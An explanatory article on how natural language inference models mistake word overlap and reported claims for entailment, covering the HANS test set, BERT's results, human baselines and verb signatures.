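# How natural language inference models mistake word overlap and reported claims for entailment

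## What an NLI model judges and how it can go wrong

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another text that is taken as true (the premise). An NLI model picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if the premise leaves it open. Researchers use the task to test how well computers handle meaning. Software that checks whether a source supports a claim also often uses an NLI model, with the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and counts the claim as supported if the label is entailment.

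NLI models make two mistakes that matter a good deal for that use. The premise "The auditor said the bank misled the regulator" illustrates both when paired with two hypotheses.

- The bank misled the regulator.
- The regulator misled the bank.

Neither hypothesis follows from the premise. The first is only what the auditor said, and the premise would still be true if the auditor were mistaken or lying. A model that answers "entailment" here has treated an attributed claim (one that a text reports as someone's belief, statement or accusation without asserting it) as a fact the text states. The second hypothesis reverses the accusation, and a model that accepts it has probably relied on the shared words. Both pairs follow patterns in HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen presented in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to expose such errors.

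### What counts as entailment

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis when the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. By that standard, the premise in the auditor example clearly does not entail the hypothesis, because auditors can be wrong. The auditor could have said exactly this even if the bank misled nobody.

People who build NLI datasets have reasons for using a looser standard. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives counterexamples to each of the logical definitions. The standard just given counts too much as entailment, because a self-contradictory text can never be true and therefore entails everything. For example, a text that both affirmed and denied that Oswego is New York's capital would entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. The standard also excludes inferences that any reader would draw, such as the one from "There are Algerians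 in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France." The first does not strictly imply the second, since Paris could come to belong to another country. Under the most widely cited alternative, from Ido Dagan and colleagues in 2009, a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true.

Crowdsourced datasets collect readers' judgments on a large scale. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a Stanford corpus of 570,152 pairs. Workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".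 *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended this procedure to MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, whose premises come from ten kinds of text, including government reports, telephone calls, fiction and travel guides. Researchers trained most of the models in this literature on MNLI's 392,702 training pairs.

For entailment, the MNLI instructions required a sentence that was "definitely correct", given the line of text and what the worker knew about the world, but each worker decided what counted as definite. Each training pair has only one label, the one its hypothesis was written to fit. Williams and colleagues had four more people label each development and test pair and took the majority of the five labels. All five agreed on 58.2% of these pairs, and a single person's label matched the majority's 88.7% of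 the time. In *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), annotators decided whether the hypothesis was "very probably" true of the same scene, a deliberate departure from SNLI's "definitely". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the whole approach as "entailment by democracy", reasonable for studying how people use language but lacking any standard for deciding whether an inference is correct.

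A reader who trusts auditors may well infer from the auditor's claim that the bank most probably misled the regulator. If most readers would infer this, "entailment" is the right label under the loose 2009 definition. Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, describe two views. On the sentence-meaning view, a system should model what follows from words and grammar, regardless of context. On the speaker-meaning view, which Ross and Pavlick adopt, it should model what people take a sentence to convey in its setting. Accepting the attributed claim is clearly an error on the first view and arguably one on the second. Accepting the reversed claim is an error on both, since hardly anyone would infer it.

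*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from the wording and grammar, from implied ones, which need a further step such as world knowledge or a guess at what the speaker meant. Inferring what the bank did from what the auditor said could only be the implied kind, because it assumes that the auditor is right. Korman and colleagues drop "most probably" and require that a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the hypothesis. They argue that "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it overwhelmingly likely that John lost but does not entail it, because somebody wins and nothing in the text excludes John. Similarly, an auditor's good record may make the accusation likely, but the auditor could still be wrong.

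### How a model arrives at a label

The standard recipe for an NLI model comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, the paper that introduced the language model of that name. BERT first learns from books and Wikipedia, mainly by filling in hidden words. To adapt it to NLI, one joins the premise and the hypothesis into a single sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. BERT's smaller version turns every item in the sequence into a list of 768 numbers, and the list at the front marker, C, represents the pair as a whole. The only new part is a final layer with one set of weights, w, for each label. Multiplying w by C gives the label a score, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one:

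p(label) = exp(w_label · C) / [exp(w_entailment · C) + exp(w_neutral · C) + exp(w_contradiction · C)]

Fine-tuning then runs through the MNLI training pairs three times, adjusting the new weights and all 110 million of BERT's parameters to raise the probability of each pair's annotated label. The finished model might give the auditor pair probabilities of 0.90 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, and it would predict entailment because that probability is the highest. The smaller BERT reached 84.6% accuracy on MNLI test pairs and the larger one 86.7%.

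This procedure doesn't favor any particular way of reaching the label. If counting shared words gives the right label on most training pairs, it lowers the training error. A rule that gets most training examples right without using the meaning of the sentences is called a shortcut.

A large language model can do the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave models the two texts with an instruction that ended "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction." For the open models, they took whichever of the three words had the highest probability. Two of these models, Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 32B, reached 88.9% and 89.3% on MNLI, although the experimenters had not trained them on the task. These scores were slightly above the 87.8% of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they had fine-tuned. Other models did worse: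 GPT-4o reached 81.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 74.2% and Muse Glimmer 30B 67.2%. One reason is that a prompted model may favor one answer word regardless of the pair, and this bias explains Muse Glimmer's low score.

A prompt can also include solved examples. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small models and found that the label of a single example significantly changed the accuracy of most of them. An example of entailment worked best.

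A high MNLI score is poor evidence that a model inferred its answers rather than relying on surface cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed every noun from the test pairs. In the auditor example, the premise would become "The said the misled the" and both hypotheses would become "The misled the", so no reader could tell who misled whom. Every system that answered without reasoning first still kept between 36% and 72% of its margin above chance on MNLI. The same systems kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a corpus for which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Much of MNLI can therefore be solved from surface cues that remain after the nouns are removed. The models also seem able to draw the inferences, since all eight language models scored 93% or more on 148 new pairs that kept their nouns but lacked the best-known cues.

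### Embedded clauses and shared words

In the auditor sentence, "the bank misled the regulator" is an embedded clause, a clause inside another. Whether a reader may take such a clause as true depends on what surrounds it. Linguists call the surrounding context veridical if it lets the reader infer that the clause is true, and non-veridical if it does not. "Realized that" is veridical, because one cannot realize something that is false. "Said that" and "believed that" are non-veridical, because people say and believe false things all the time. (Verbs also differ in what happens under negation, and linguists record the whole pattern as the verb's signature.)

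A writer can attribute a claim with an adverb instead of a verb of saying. "Allegedly, the bank misled the regulator" commits the writer only to the existence of an allegation. In one MNLI training pair that McCoy and colleagues reprint, the premise mentions a column "arguing that liberal education reform has been an unmitigated failure", and the hypothesis states the failure as fact. The correct label is not entailment, but a reader has to notice "arguing" in the middle of a long sentence to see why.

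| Premise | Does "The bank misled the regulator" follow? | Does the premise contain all its words? |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor realized that the bank misled the regulator. | Yes | Yes |
| The auditor said that the bank misled the regulator. | No | Yes |
| The auditor believed that the bank misled the regulator. | No | Yes |
| Allegedly, the bank misled the regulator. | No | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row, so a rule that looks only at shared words can't tell the hypotheses apart. The simplest such rule, the lexical overlap heuristic, predicts "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The words of the auditor premise are {the, auditor, said, bank, misled, regulator}. "The bank misled the regulator" and "The regulator misled the bank" both consist of the words {the, bank, misled, regulator}, which are all in the premise, so the rule labels both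 hypotheses as entailed. The two hypotheses differ only in word order, which the rule ignores.

The rule often gives the right answer. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" and entails it. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", it still contains every word of the hypothesis but no longer entails it.

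A stricter rule could require the hypothesis to appear in the premise as an unbroken run of words. It would reject "The regulator misled the bank" but still accept "The bank misled the regulator", because the premise contains it word for word. A model could therefore reliably identify who did what to whom and still accept every attributed claim. To judge the attributed claim here correctly, it must also take account of "said", which does not appear in the hypothesis.

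The reversed claim could arguably be labeled either neutral or contradiction. The auditor's statement leaves open whether the regulator also misled the bank, which suggests neutral. But annotators often assume that both texts describe the same event, and then "The regulator misled the bank" can look like a contradiction of what the auditor said. Bowman and colleagues met the same problem with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. McCoy and colleagues avoided the issue by merging neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment. The distinction matters little for checking sources, since neither label means that the source supports the claim.

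### From "entailment" to "supported"

*Exploring Factual Entailment with NLI* (Mor-Lan and Levi, 2024) notes that automated fact-checking relies mostly on NLI to verify claims. The evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. An NLI model or language model in this role is a support checker. Suppose a draft article states as fact that the bank misled the regulator, and cites a news report that contains only the auditor's statement that it did. If the checker returns "entailment", the software marks the sentence as supported (some systems also turn the entailment probability into a score). A careful editor would have restored "the auditor said", but the software lets the sentence through, and a contested accusation is published as fact with a citation.

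"Supported" can mean at least three things here: that the text asserts the claim, that it makes the claim more likely, or that the claim is true. In the auditor case, the text asserts only that the auditor made the claim. It presumably makes the claim more likely, if auditors accuse guilty banks more often than innocent ones. The sentence isn't enough to determine whether the claim is true.

Mor-Lan and Levi measured how often one sentence makes another more likely without entailing it. They say that a premise factually supports a hypothesis if learning that the premise is true makes the hypothesis more likely. For instance, learning that Twitter has locked Donald Trump's account makes it more likely that Facebook has done so too, but doesn't entail it. They labeled 1,507 pairs of sentences from 211 news articles for both factual support and ordinary NLI. Of the pairs in which the first sentence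 factually supported the second, 84% were not entailments. Among 500 pairs from MNLI, the figure was 32%, probably because workers had written those hypotheses to fit the labels. A checker that requires entailment will therefore reject most of the evidence in news articles, but one that accepts anything that makes a claim more likely will pass the auditor's accusation as if the source had confirmed it.

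Whether a sentence is entailed is a separate question from whether it is true. "The moon is made of green cheese" entails that the moon is made of cheese, though both are false. Korman and colleagues also imagine the transcript of a witness who testifies to being at a friend's house at 7:30 one evening, and later to being at the gym at that same time. They hold that the transcript entails that the witness was at the friend's house, even though a reader would have no good reason to believe it. A claim that isn't entailed may also be true. The bank may really have misled the regulator, and a "neutral" label on the auditor's sentence is no evidence that it did not.

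Language models also use outside knowledge when they compare a claim with its evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six models yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark in which each question comes with passages of evidence. Without the passages, the models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the biomedical facts. A support checker that relies on such knowledge may approve a true claim that the cited source never makes.

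## Test sets built to expose word-overlap shortcuts

An ordinary test set rarely shows whether a model predicts entailment from shared words, because this shortcut gives the right label on most of its pairs. To test for it, researchers have to write pairs on which it gives the wrong label. Several groups did so in 2018, each with one or two constructions, and HANS covered thirty in 2019.

### The tests of 2018

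*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tests the model InferSent on pairs of sentences that make comparisons. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails itself and contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman", yet both hypotheses contain the same words. A model that ignores word order has to give both pairs the same label, so it can't score above 50%. InferSent converts each sentence into a list of numbers and then compares the two lists. After training on SNLI, it scored 84.8% on SNLI's own test pairs but only 50.4% on the comparisons, most of which it labeled entailment.

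In other versions, one sentence had "more" where the other had "less", or one had an added "not". InferSent again scored about 50% or lower, but this time it tended to predict contradiction regardless of word order. It seems to have learned at least two crude rules, that shared words mean entailment and that a single opposed or negating word means contradiction.

Both rules fit the SNLI data. When Dasgupta and colleagues ranked SNLI's pairs by overlap, only 8.5% of the top thousand were contradictions, compared with a third of the whole corpus. But 40.7% were neutral, so high overlap in SNLI is better evidence against contradiction than for entailment. McCoy and colleagues later found the same problem in BERT. After training on MNLI, it correctly labeled every entailed same-word pair in the comparisons, but only 28% of the short non-entailed pairs and 26% of the long ones.

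In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began by reading 100 wrong answers on MNLI from the best model of its type. They attributed 29% of these errors to word overlap, more than to any other cause. In some cases, the model wrongly predicted entailment for texts that shared many words. In others, it labeled an entailment as neutral because the texts shared very few.

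A large-scale test of this added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The addition is always true, so it doesn't change the correct label, but it brings in words that the premise usually lacks. The accuracy of four published models fell from 70–74% to 47–58%. The reduced overlap evidently pushed the models toward "neutral", since wrong "neutral" predictions made up a larger share of their errors, rising from 35% to 86% for InferSent.

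The phrase is strange. Annotators still agreed with the original labels 91% of the time, but the models' training data contained nothing like it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) found that further training on a small number of such examples closed the gap. The low scores therefore partly measure how unfamiliar the phrase was. Another of Naik and colleagues' tests avoids this problem by replacing one word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". No model got more than 36.4% of these right, and about 86% of the errors were wrong predictions of entailment.

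A test set can also be solvable without the skill it is meant to test. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, turned hypotheses such as "A woman is using a large umbrella" into "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Three models trained on SNLI recognized between 1% and 5% of these reversals as contradictions. But the reversed sentences are absurd, and a model that saw only the hypotheses learned to spot 96% of them. Swapping the names of two people gives more plausible sentences, and the three models scored between 0% and 4% on these swaps, though there were only 69 pairs.

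The direct forerunner of HANS was a pilot by McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*. "Alice believes Mary is lying" contains the consecutive words "Alice believes Mary" but doesn't entail them, since someone who thinks Mary is lying presumably does not believe her. McCoy and Linzen generated 200 pairs of this kind with the verbs "heard", "believed", "felt" and "claimed", using words and verb-object combinations that occur in MNLI. Three crowd workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept the 88 for which at least two workers agreed that the example made sense and that the hypothesis did not follow.

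McCoy and Linzen then tested five versions of a neural network that differed only in their training before MNLI. The versions scored between 61% and 75% on MNLI and between 3% and 24% on the 88 pairs. Most of the right answers on the 88 pairs were for premises that happened to contain a negation, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance". When they deleted the negation words, no version scored above 3%.

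HANS contains sentence pairs that test for two different errors on premises that report beliefs or statements. Given the premise "Alice believes Mary is lying," a model that infers "Alice believes Mary" has misparsed the sentence, while a model that infers "Mary is lying" may have parsed it correctly but treated Alice's belief as fact.

### How HANS works

The name stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, and the test set targets three heuristics. The examples come from McCoy and colleagues.

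| Heuristic | It predicts entailment if the hypothesis is | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up entirely of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words in the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
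| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The heuristics are nested, because a complete clause from the premise is also an unbroken run of words, and any such run contains only the premise's words. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore accept everything that the other two accept.

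McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups of pairs separate to tell the heuristics apart. No hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and none in the subsequence group is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. On the non-entailed pairs, a model that used only the constituent heuristic would fail only in the constituent group. A model that used the subsequence heuristic would fail in the subsequence group as well, and one that used the lexical overlap heuristic would fail in all three.

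Each group has ten templates, which are sentence frames with slots. The heuristic gives the right label for five of them and the wrong label for the other five. One template pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program generated 1,000 pairs from each of the thirty templates, or 30,000 in all, half of them entailments.

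McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that were all plausible subjects or objects for the verbs, so that no model could reject a hypothesis for being absurd. This control apparently worked, since *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that a model given only the hypotheses scored between 48% and 50% on the three groups. They also chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the template requires. Otherwise, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" would be an unfair test for a model trained only on examples where "believed" takes a noun as its object, as in "I believed the man".

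McCoy and colleagues scored three-label models on HANS's two labels by taking each model's most probable label and then merging "neutral" and "contradiction". A model that gave 0.40 to entailment, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction would count as predicting entailment, even though the other two labels add up to 0.60. Such cases were very rare because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability, so adding the neutral and contradiction scores before choosing a label made little difference. Merging the labels before training also gave similar results.

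A model that picked one of its three labels at random would get about 67% of the non-entailed pairs right, not the 50% that McCoy and colleagues give as chance, because two of them count as correct. Scores near zero on those pairs therefore can't come from guessing.

### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words between the two texts without using word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence. SPINN receives a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar, and follows it to combine phrases. BERT was the strongest NLI model of the four.

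| Model | MNLI | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

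Every model scored at least 93% on examples where the correct answer was entailment, but nine of the twelve scores on the remaining examples were below 10%. An average over the whole test set would obscure this gap. BERT's average is about 55%, and a model that always answered "entailment" would get 50%.

DA and ESIM failed equally in all three groups, as the lexical overlap heuristic predicts. DA ignores word order, and ESIM, which has access to it, apparently made no use of it here. SPINN's parse trees seem to have helped a little with subsequences and constituents. BERT did worse on subsequences than on constituents, which none of the nested heuristics predicts on its own. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT may follow a broad heuristic with exceptions for some special cases.

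The results by template suggest that BERT usually treats word overlap as entailment, with some exceptions. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It also scored 0% on passives, inferring from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators had helped the managers. But it scored 39% on conjunctions, where the correct answer was to reject inferences such as "The presidents saw the tourists" from "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists".

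BERT's 39% on the non-entailed conjunction pairs overstates its performance, because part of that success came from a general reluctance to accept hypotheses from sentences of this form. It answered "entailment" for only 77% of the conjunction pairs where the hypothesis does follow, by far its lowest score on any entailed template, and for 61% of those where it does not.

### Reported speech in HANS

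McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to study grammatical shortcuts, but some of its constituent templates also test whether a model accepts attributed claims. In the table below, the hypothesis is the clause in italics.

| Context of the clause | The clause follows | BERT correct | The clause does not follow | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | The president remembered that *the actors performed*. | 99% | The tourists said that *the lawyer saw the banker*. | 22% |
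| Adverb | Certainly *the lawyers resigned*. | 100% | Probably *the artists saw the authors*. | 8% |
| "Because", "unless", "if" | Because *the banker ran*, the doctors saw the professors. | 100% | Unless *the senators ran*, the professors recommended the doctor. | 50% |

The constituent heuristic explains why the scores on the left are so high and those on the right so low. "The lawyer saw the banker" is a complete clause in the sentence about the tourists, just as "the actors performed" is in the sentence about the president. The words that determine whether the clause follows ("said", "remembered", "probably") are all outside the clause, so the heuristic ignores them. A model that used this heuristic would answer "entailment" in all six cases, scoring 100% on the left and 0% on the right.

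BERT comes close to this with adverbs but departs from it elsewhere. It predicted entailment for 99% of the clauses after verbs like "remembered" and for 78% of those after verbs like "said", a difference of 21 percentage points where a perfect model would have 100. The difference was 8 points for adverbs and 50 for conjunctions such as "because" and "unless". BERT thus made some use of the surrounding words, more of "unless" than of "said", and hardly any of "probably". The other three models made almost none of the verb: they scored 0% or 1% on the "said" pairs. On the "probably" pairs all three scored 0%. (The adverbs in HANS include "supposedly", the nearest it comes to "allegedly".)

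The lexical overlap and subsequence heuristics predict the same results for these pairs, so the table can't show that BERT used the constituent heuristic in particular. It also doesn't rule out that BERT instead learned from MNLI's annotators to take speakers at their word, as people often do. But that wouldn't explain BERT's other failures in the constituent group. It scored 1% on pairs like "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author", from which it inferred that the athletes saw the author. Given "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned", it always inferred that the doctors resigned. Neither sentence has a speaker to trust, and BERT did worse on both than on "said". An overlap shortcut explains all of these errors, though trust in speakers may have added to those on "said".

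### How people did on the same pairs

We could learn little about models from low HANS scores if people also failed, so McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from crowd workers and from three linguists who didn't know the project. The linguists averaged 97% and the crowd workers 76%. Crowd workers from the same population had reached 92% on MNLI in earlier work, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too.

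The crowd workers, however, made errors about equally often on both labels. They got 75% of entailed pairs and 77% of non-entailed pairs right, whereas BERT scored at least 95% on every entailed group and at most 16% on every non-entailed group. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are unlikely to have caused the human errors.

The crowd figures exclude 105 of the 200 participants because they missed at least one control question. Each person judged 57 pairs and ten controls, five with identical sentences and five with a simple negation ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The doctor did not see the lawyer"). The excluded participants spent 4.2 seconds on each item, compared with 8.9 seconds for the rest, so many of them were probably rushing.

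The 76% therefore describes careful crowd workers. But the exclusions probably don't explain the balance between the labels, because a person who relied only on word overlap would have passed all ten controls. An identical sentence adds no new words, and the negated one adds "did", "not" and "see".

Particular constructions can still mislead people even when their average results are balanced. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some afterwards said that Jerry had played the violin. HANS has a template of this type. *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, a follow-up by Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), also reports parallels between a model's errors and human ones such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

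### From the errors to the rule behind them

The HANS results show that the four models behaved as if they followed an overlap rule, but they don't establish that the models actually followed one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the general difficulty using the distinction between performance, or outward behavior, and competence, the internal rules that explain it. A system can perform well by using tricks or perform badly despite having the relevant competence.

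BERT may be a case of the latter. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on the HANS examples that swapped subject and object. They think BERT probably had the information but got little training in using it for inference, because few pairs in MNLI contradict the heuristics.

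HANS also has no examples with less overlap for comparison, since every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. The models might therefore have answered "entailment" because the sentences were short or unlike anything in MNLI, rather than because of the overlap.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, supplied the comparison with pairs that people had written. They trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, sorting the pairs by the proportion of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

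overlap = (words shared by hypothesis and premise) / (words in the hypothesis)

At full overlap, BERT got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right but only 13.3% of the others, much as on HANS. In one of these SNLI pairs, the premise has a young lady hugging an old man, and the hypothesis has a young man hugging an old man. When the overlap was between 80% and just under 100%, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose to 83.0%, so a new word or two in the hypothesis was usually enough to stop the false entailments. When the overlap was above zero but below 20%, BERT often missed real entailments instead, getting 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. Naik and colleagues likewise found that adding words to the hypothesis moved predictions toward "neutral".

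Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, warn that HANS may exaggerate how much models rely on word overlap. Its pairs also require understanding passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI. They compared HANS with MNLI pairs whose overlap was above 80%. On the non-entailed pairs, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MNLI, while RoBERTa-large, a bigger and later model, scored 56.2% and 93.6%.

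Many of the MNLI pairs have a hypothesis containing a word that is not in the premise, and Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT handles those pairs well. When every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, BERT failed on ordinary sentences as well as on those in HANS. The weakness is therefore severe but narrow. For a model that checks whether a source supports a claim, the risky case is a claim that repeats the source's wording exactly and drops only the attribution.

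Joshi and colleagues also distinguish necessary features from sufficient ones. A feature is *necessary* for a label to the extent that changing the feature would change the label, and *sufficient* to the extent that adding it would produce the label. Overlap is often necessary for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral. Even an ideal model would therefore use shared words, but treating them as sufficient is an error. HANS tests for this error by holding overlap fixed while the correct label varies.

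A more direct way to test whether a model depends on a cue is to remove the cue and see if the answer changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did this for BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. One language model rewrote pairs so that a surface pattern disappeared while the relation between the two texts stayed the same, and another checked the rewriting. The experimenters then measured the change in the probability of the label associated with the pattern:

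Δp = p(label | rewritten pair) − p(label | original pair)

If the average change was clearly negative, they concluded that the model had used the pattern. Of ten patterns correlated with a label in the training data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six, so a correlation in the data does not prove that a given model exploits it. The method detected the lexical overlap and negation biases, among others. One weakness of the method is that a rewrite may remove several patterns at once, which makes it harder to attribute the change to any one of them.

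In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied BERT's attention heads, the components that let the network draw on other words when it processes a given word. They switched off about half of the network's components in twelve different ways, each time keeping BERT's behavior on MNLI as close to the original as possible. The reduced networks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. One scored 41.4% on swapped subjects and objects and 18.0% on clauses under "if", while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. A third did well on clauses under "if" but not on clauses under verbs such as "believed". Identifying who did what to whom seems to depend on partly different components than recognizing that a clause is hypothetical or attributed.

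Bhaskar and colleagues found the same nine attention heads in every reduced version of BERT, including the smallest ones, whose answers on HANS matched the heuristics. Four of these heads link words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis, which is good evidence that BERT detects overlap internally. But when they removed all nine heads from the full model, its performance on HANS fell sharply. The components that allow BERT to avoid the shortcut apparently build on the ones that detect shared words, as one would expect if overlap is necessary but not sufficient.

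Two models can also have nearly the same MNLI score and rely on different shortcuts. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT models whose training differed only in random choices, such as the order of the examples. The models fell into two clusters. Those in the smaller cluster behaved as if sentences were unordered collections of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to grammatical structure and tended toward the constituent heuristic. A model from the larger cluster could reject the reversed claim in the auditor example and still accept the attributed one. The 16% that McCoy and colleagues report for BERT on the lexical overlap pairs comes from a single training run, and *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found a range from 5% to 55% over 100 runs.

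HANS contains only inputs and correct labels, so it can show that a model's answers fit a rule but not how the network computes them. Identifying the rule the network uses would require showing that its internal steps correspond to that rule. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) describes such a test, called the interchange intervention. The experimenters copy an internal value from BERT's processing of one sentence pair into its processing of another, then check whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The answers changed as predicted on large parts of a test set about word meaning and negation.

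The templates used to build HANS limit what it can measure. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a report on a large language model, describes the vocabulary of HANS as basic, and most of its sentences are short statements about people such as doctors, lawyers and actors. They have no surrounding text and give no reason to trust or doubt the speaker. A news report might quote an auditor, a rival bank and an anonymous source, and HANS doesn't measure how a model would treat each of them. Its scores also aren't error rates for real documents, because each template contributes 1,000 pairs however common or rare the construction is in ordinary writing. Changing the mix of templates would change the overall score.

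The results also come from models released in 2018 or earlier. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) criticizes researchers who cite the failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. Of ten papers on pretrained models that Bowman checked from a 2021 conference, none analyzed a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. In one experiment, BERT scored 12.9% on the non-entailed HANS pairs, while RoBERTa-large, a newer and larger model, scored 56.2% with the same training data.

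## Human judgments about embedded clauses compared with model predictions

In HANS, a clause under "said" is never labeled as entailed, because McCoy and colleagues based the labels on the meaning of the verb, but ordinary readers may judge differently. If most people who read "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" conclude that the lawyer saw the banker, a model that answers "entailment" matches their judgment, even though HANS counts the answer as wrong. Several groups have therefore asked people what they infer from embedded clauses and compared the answers with linguistic theory and model predictions.

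### Verb signatures

Linguists summarize what a verb implies about its complement (the clause or verb phrase that follows it) in a signature of two symbols separated by a slash. The first symbol gives the inference when the sentence affirms the verb, and the second when the sentence negates it. A plus means that the complement is true, a minus that it is false, and a circle that neither follows.

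| Verb | Signature | Affirmed | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| know that | +/+ | She knew that the bank lied. → The bank lied. | She did not know that the bank lied. → The bank lied. |
| manage to | +/− | The bank managed to pay. → It paid. | The bank did not manage to pay. → It did not pay. |
| refuse to | −/◦ | The bank refused to pay. → It did not pay. | The bank did not refuse to pay. → Nothing follows. |
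| say that | ◦/◦ | She said that the bank lied. → Nothing follows. | She did not say that the bank lied. → Nothing follows. |

Verbs with the signature +/+ are called factive. A signature belongs to a verb in a particular construction, so the same verb can have different signatures. "Forget that" is +/+, because both "she forgot that the door was locked" and "she didn't forget that the door was locked" imply that the door was locked. "Forget to" is −/+, because "she forgot to lock the door" implies that she didn't lock it, and "she didn't forget to lock the door" implies that she did.

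### What readers infer

Ross and Pavlick collected sentences from MNLI in which a verb takes a "that" or "to" complement, leaving out any that already contained a negation, an "if" or a passive. A program turned each sentence into two pairs, one with the original sentence as the premise and one with its negation. The hypothesis in both pairs was the complement alone. Three crowd workers rated every pair from −2 (the hypothesis is definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true). The instructions gave no examples of intermediate ratings, so that workers would decide for themselves how much common sense to use. The final set has 1,498 sentences, each with its negated version, and covers 137 verbs. The raters agreed fairly well, with one rater's scores correlating with the average of the other two at 0.78 for affirmative sentences and 0.74 for negated ones.

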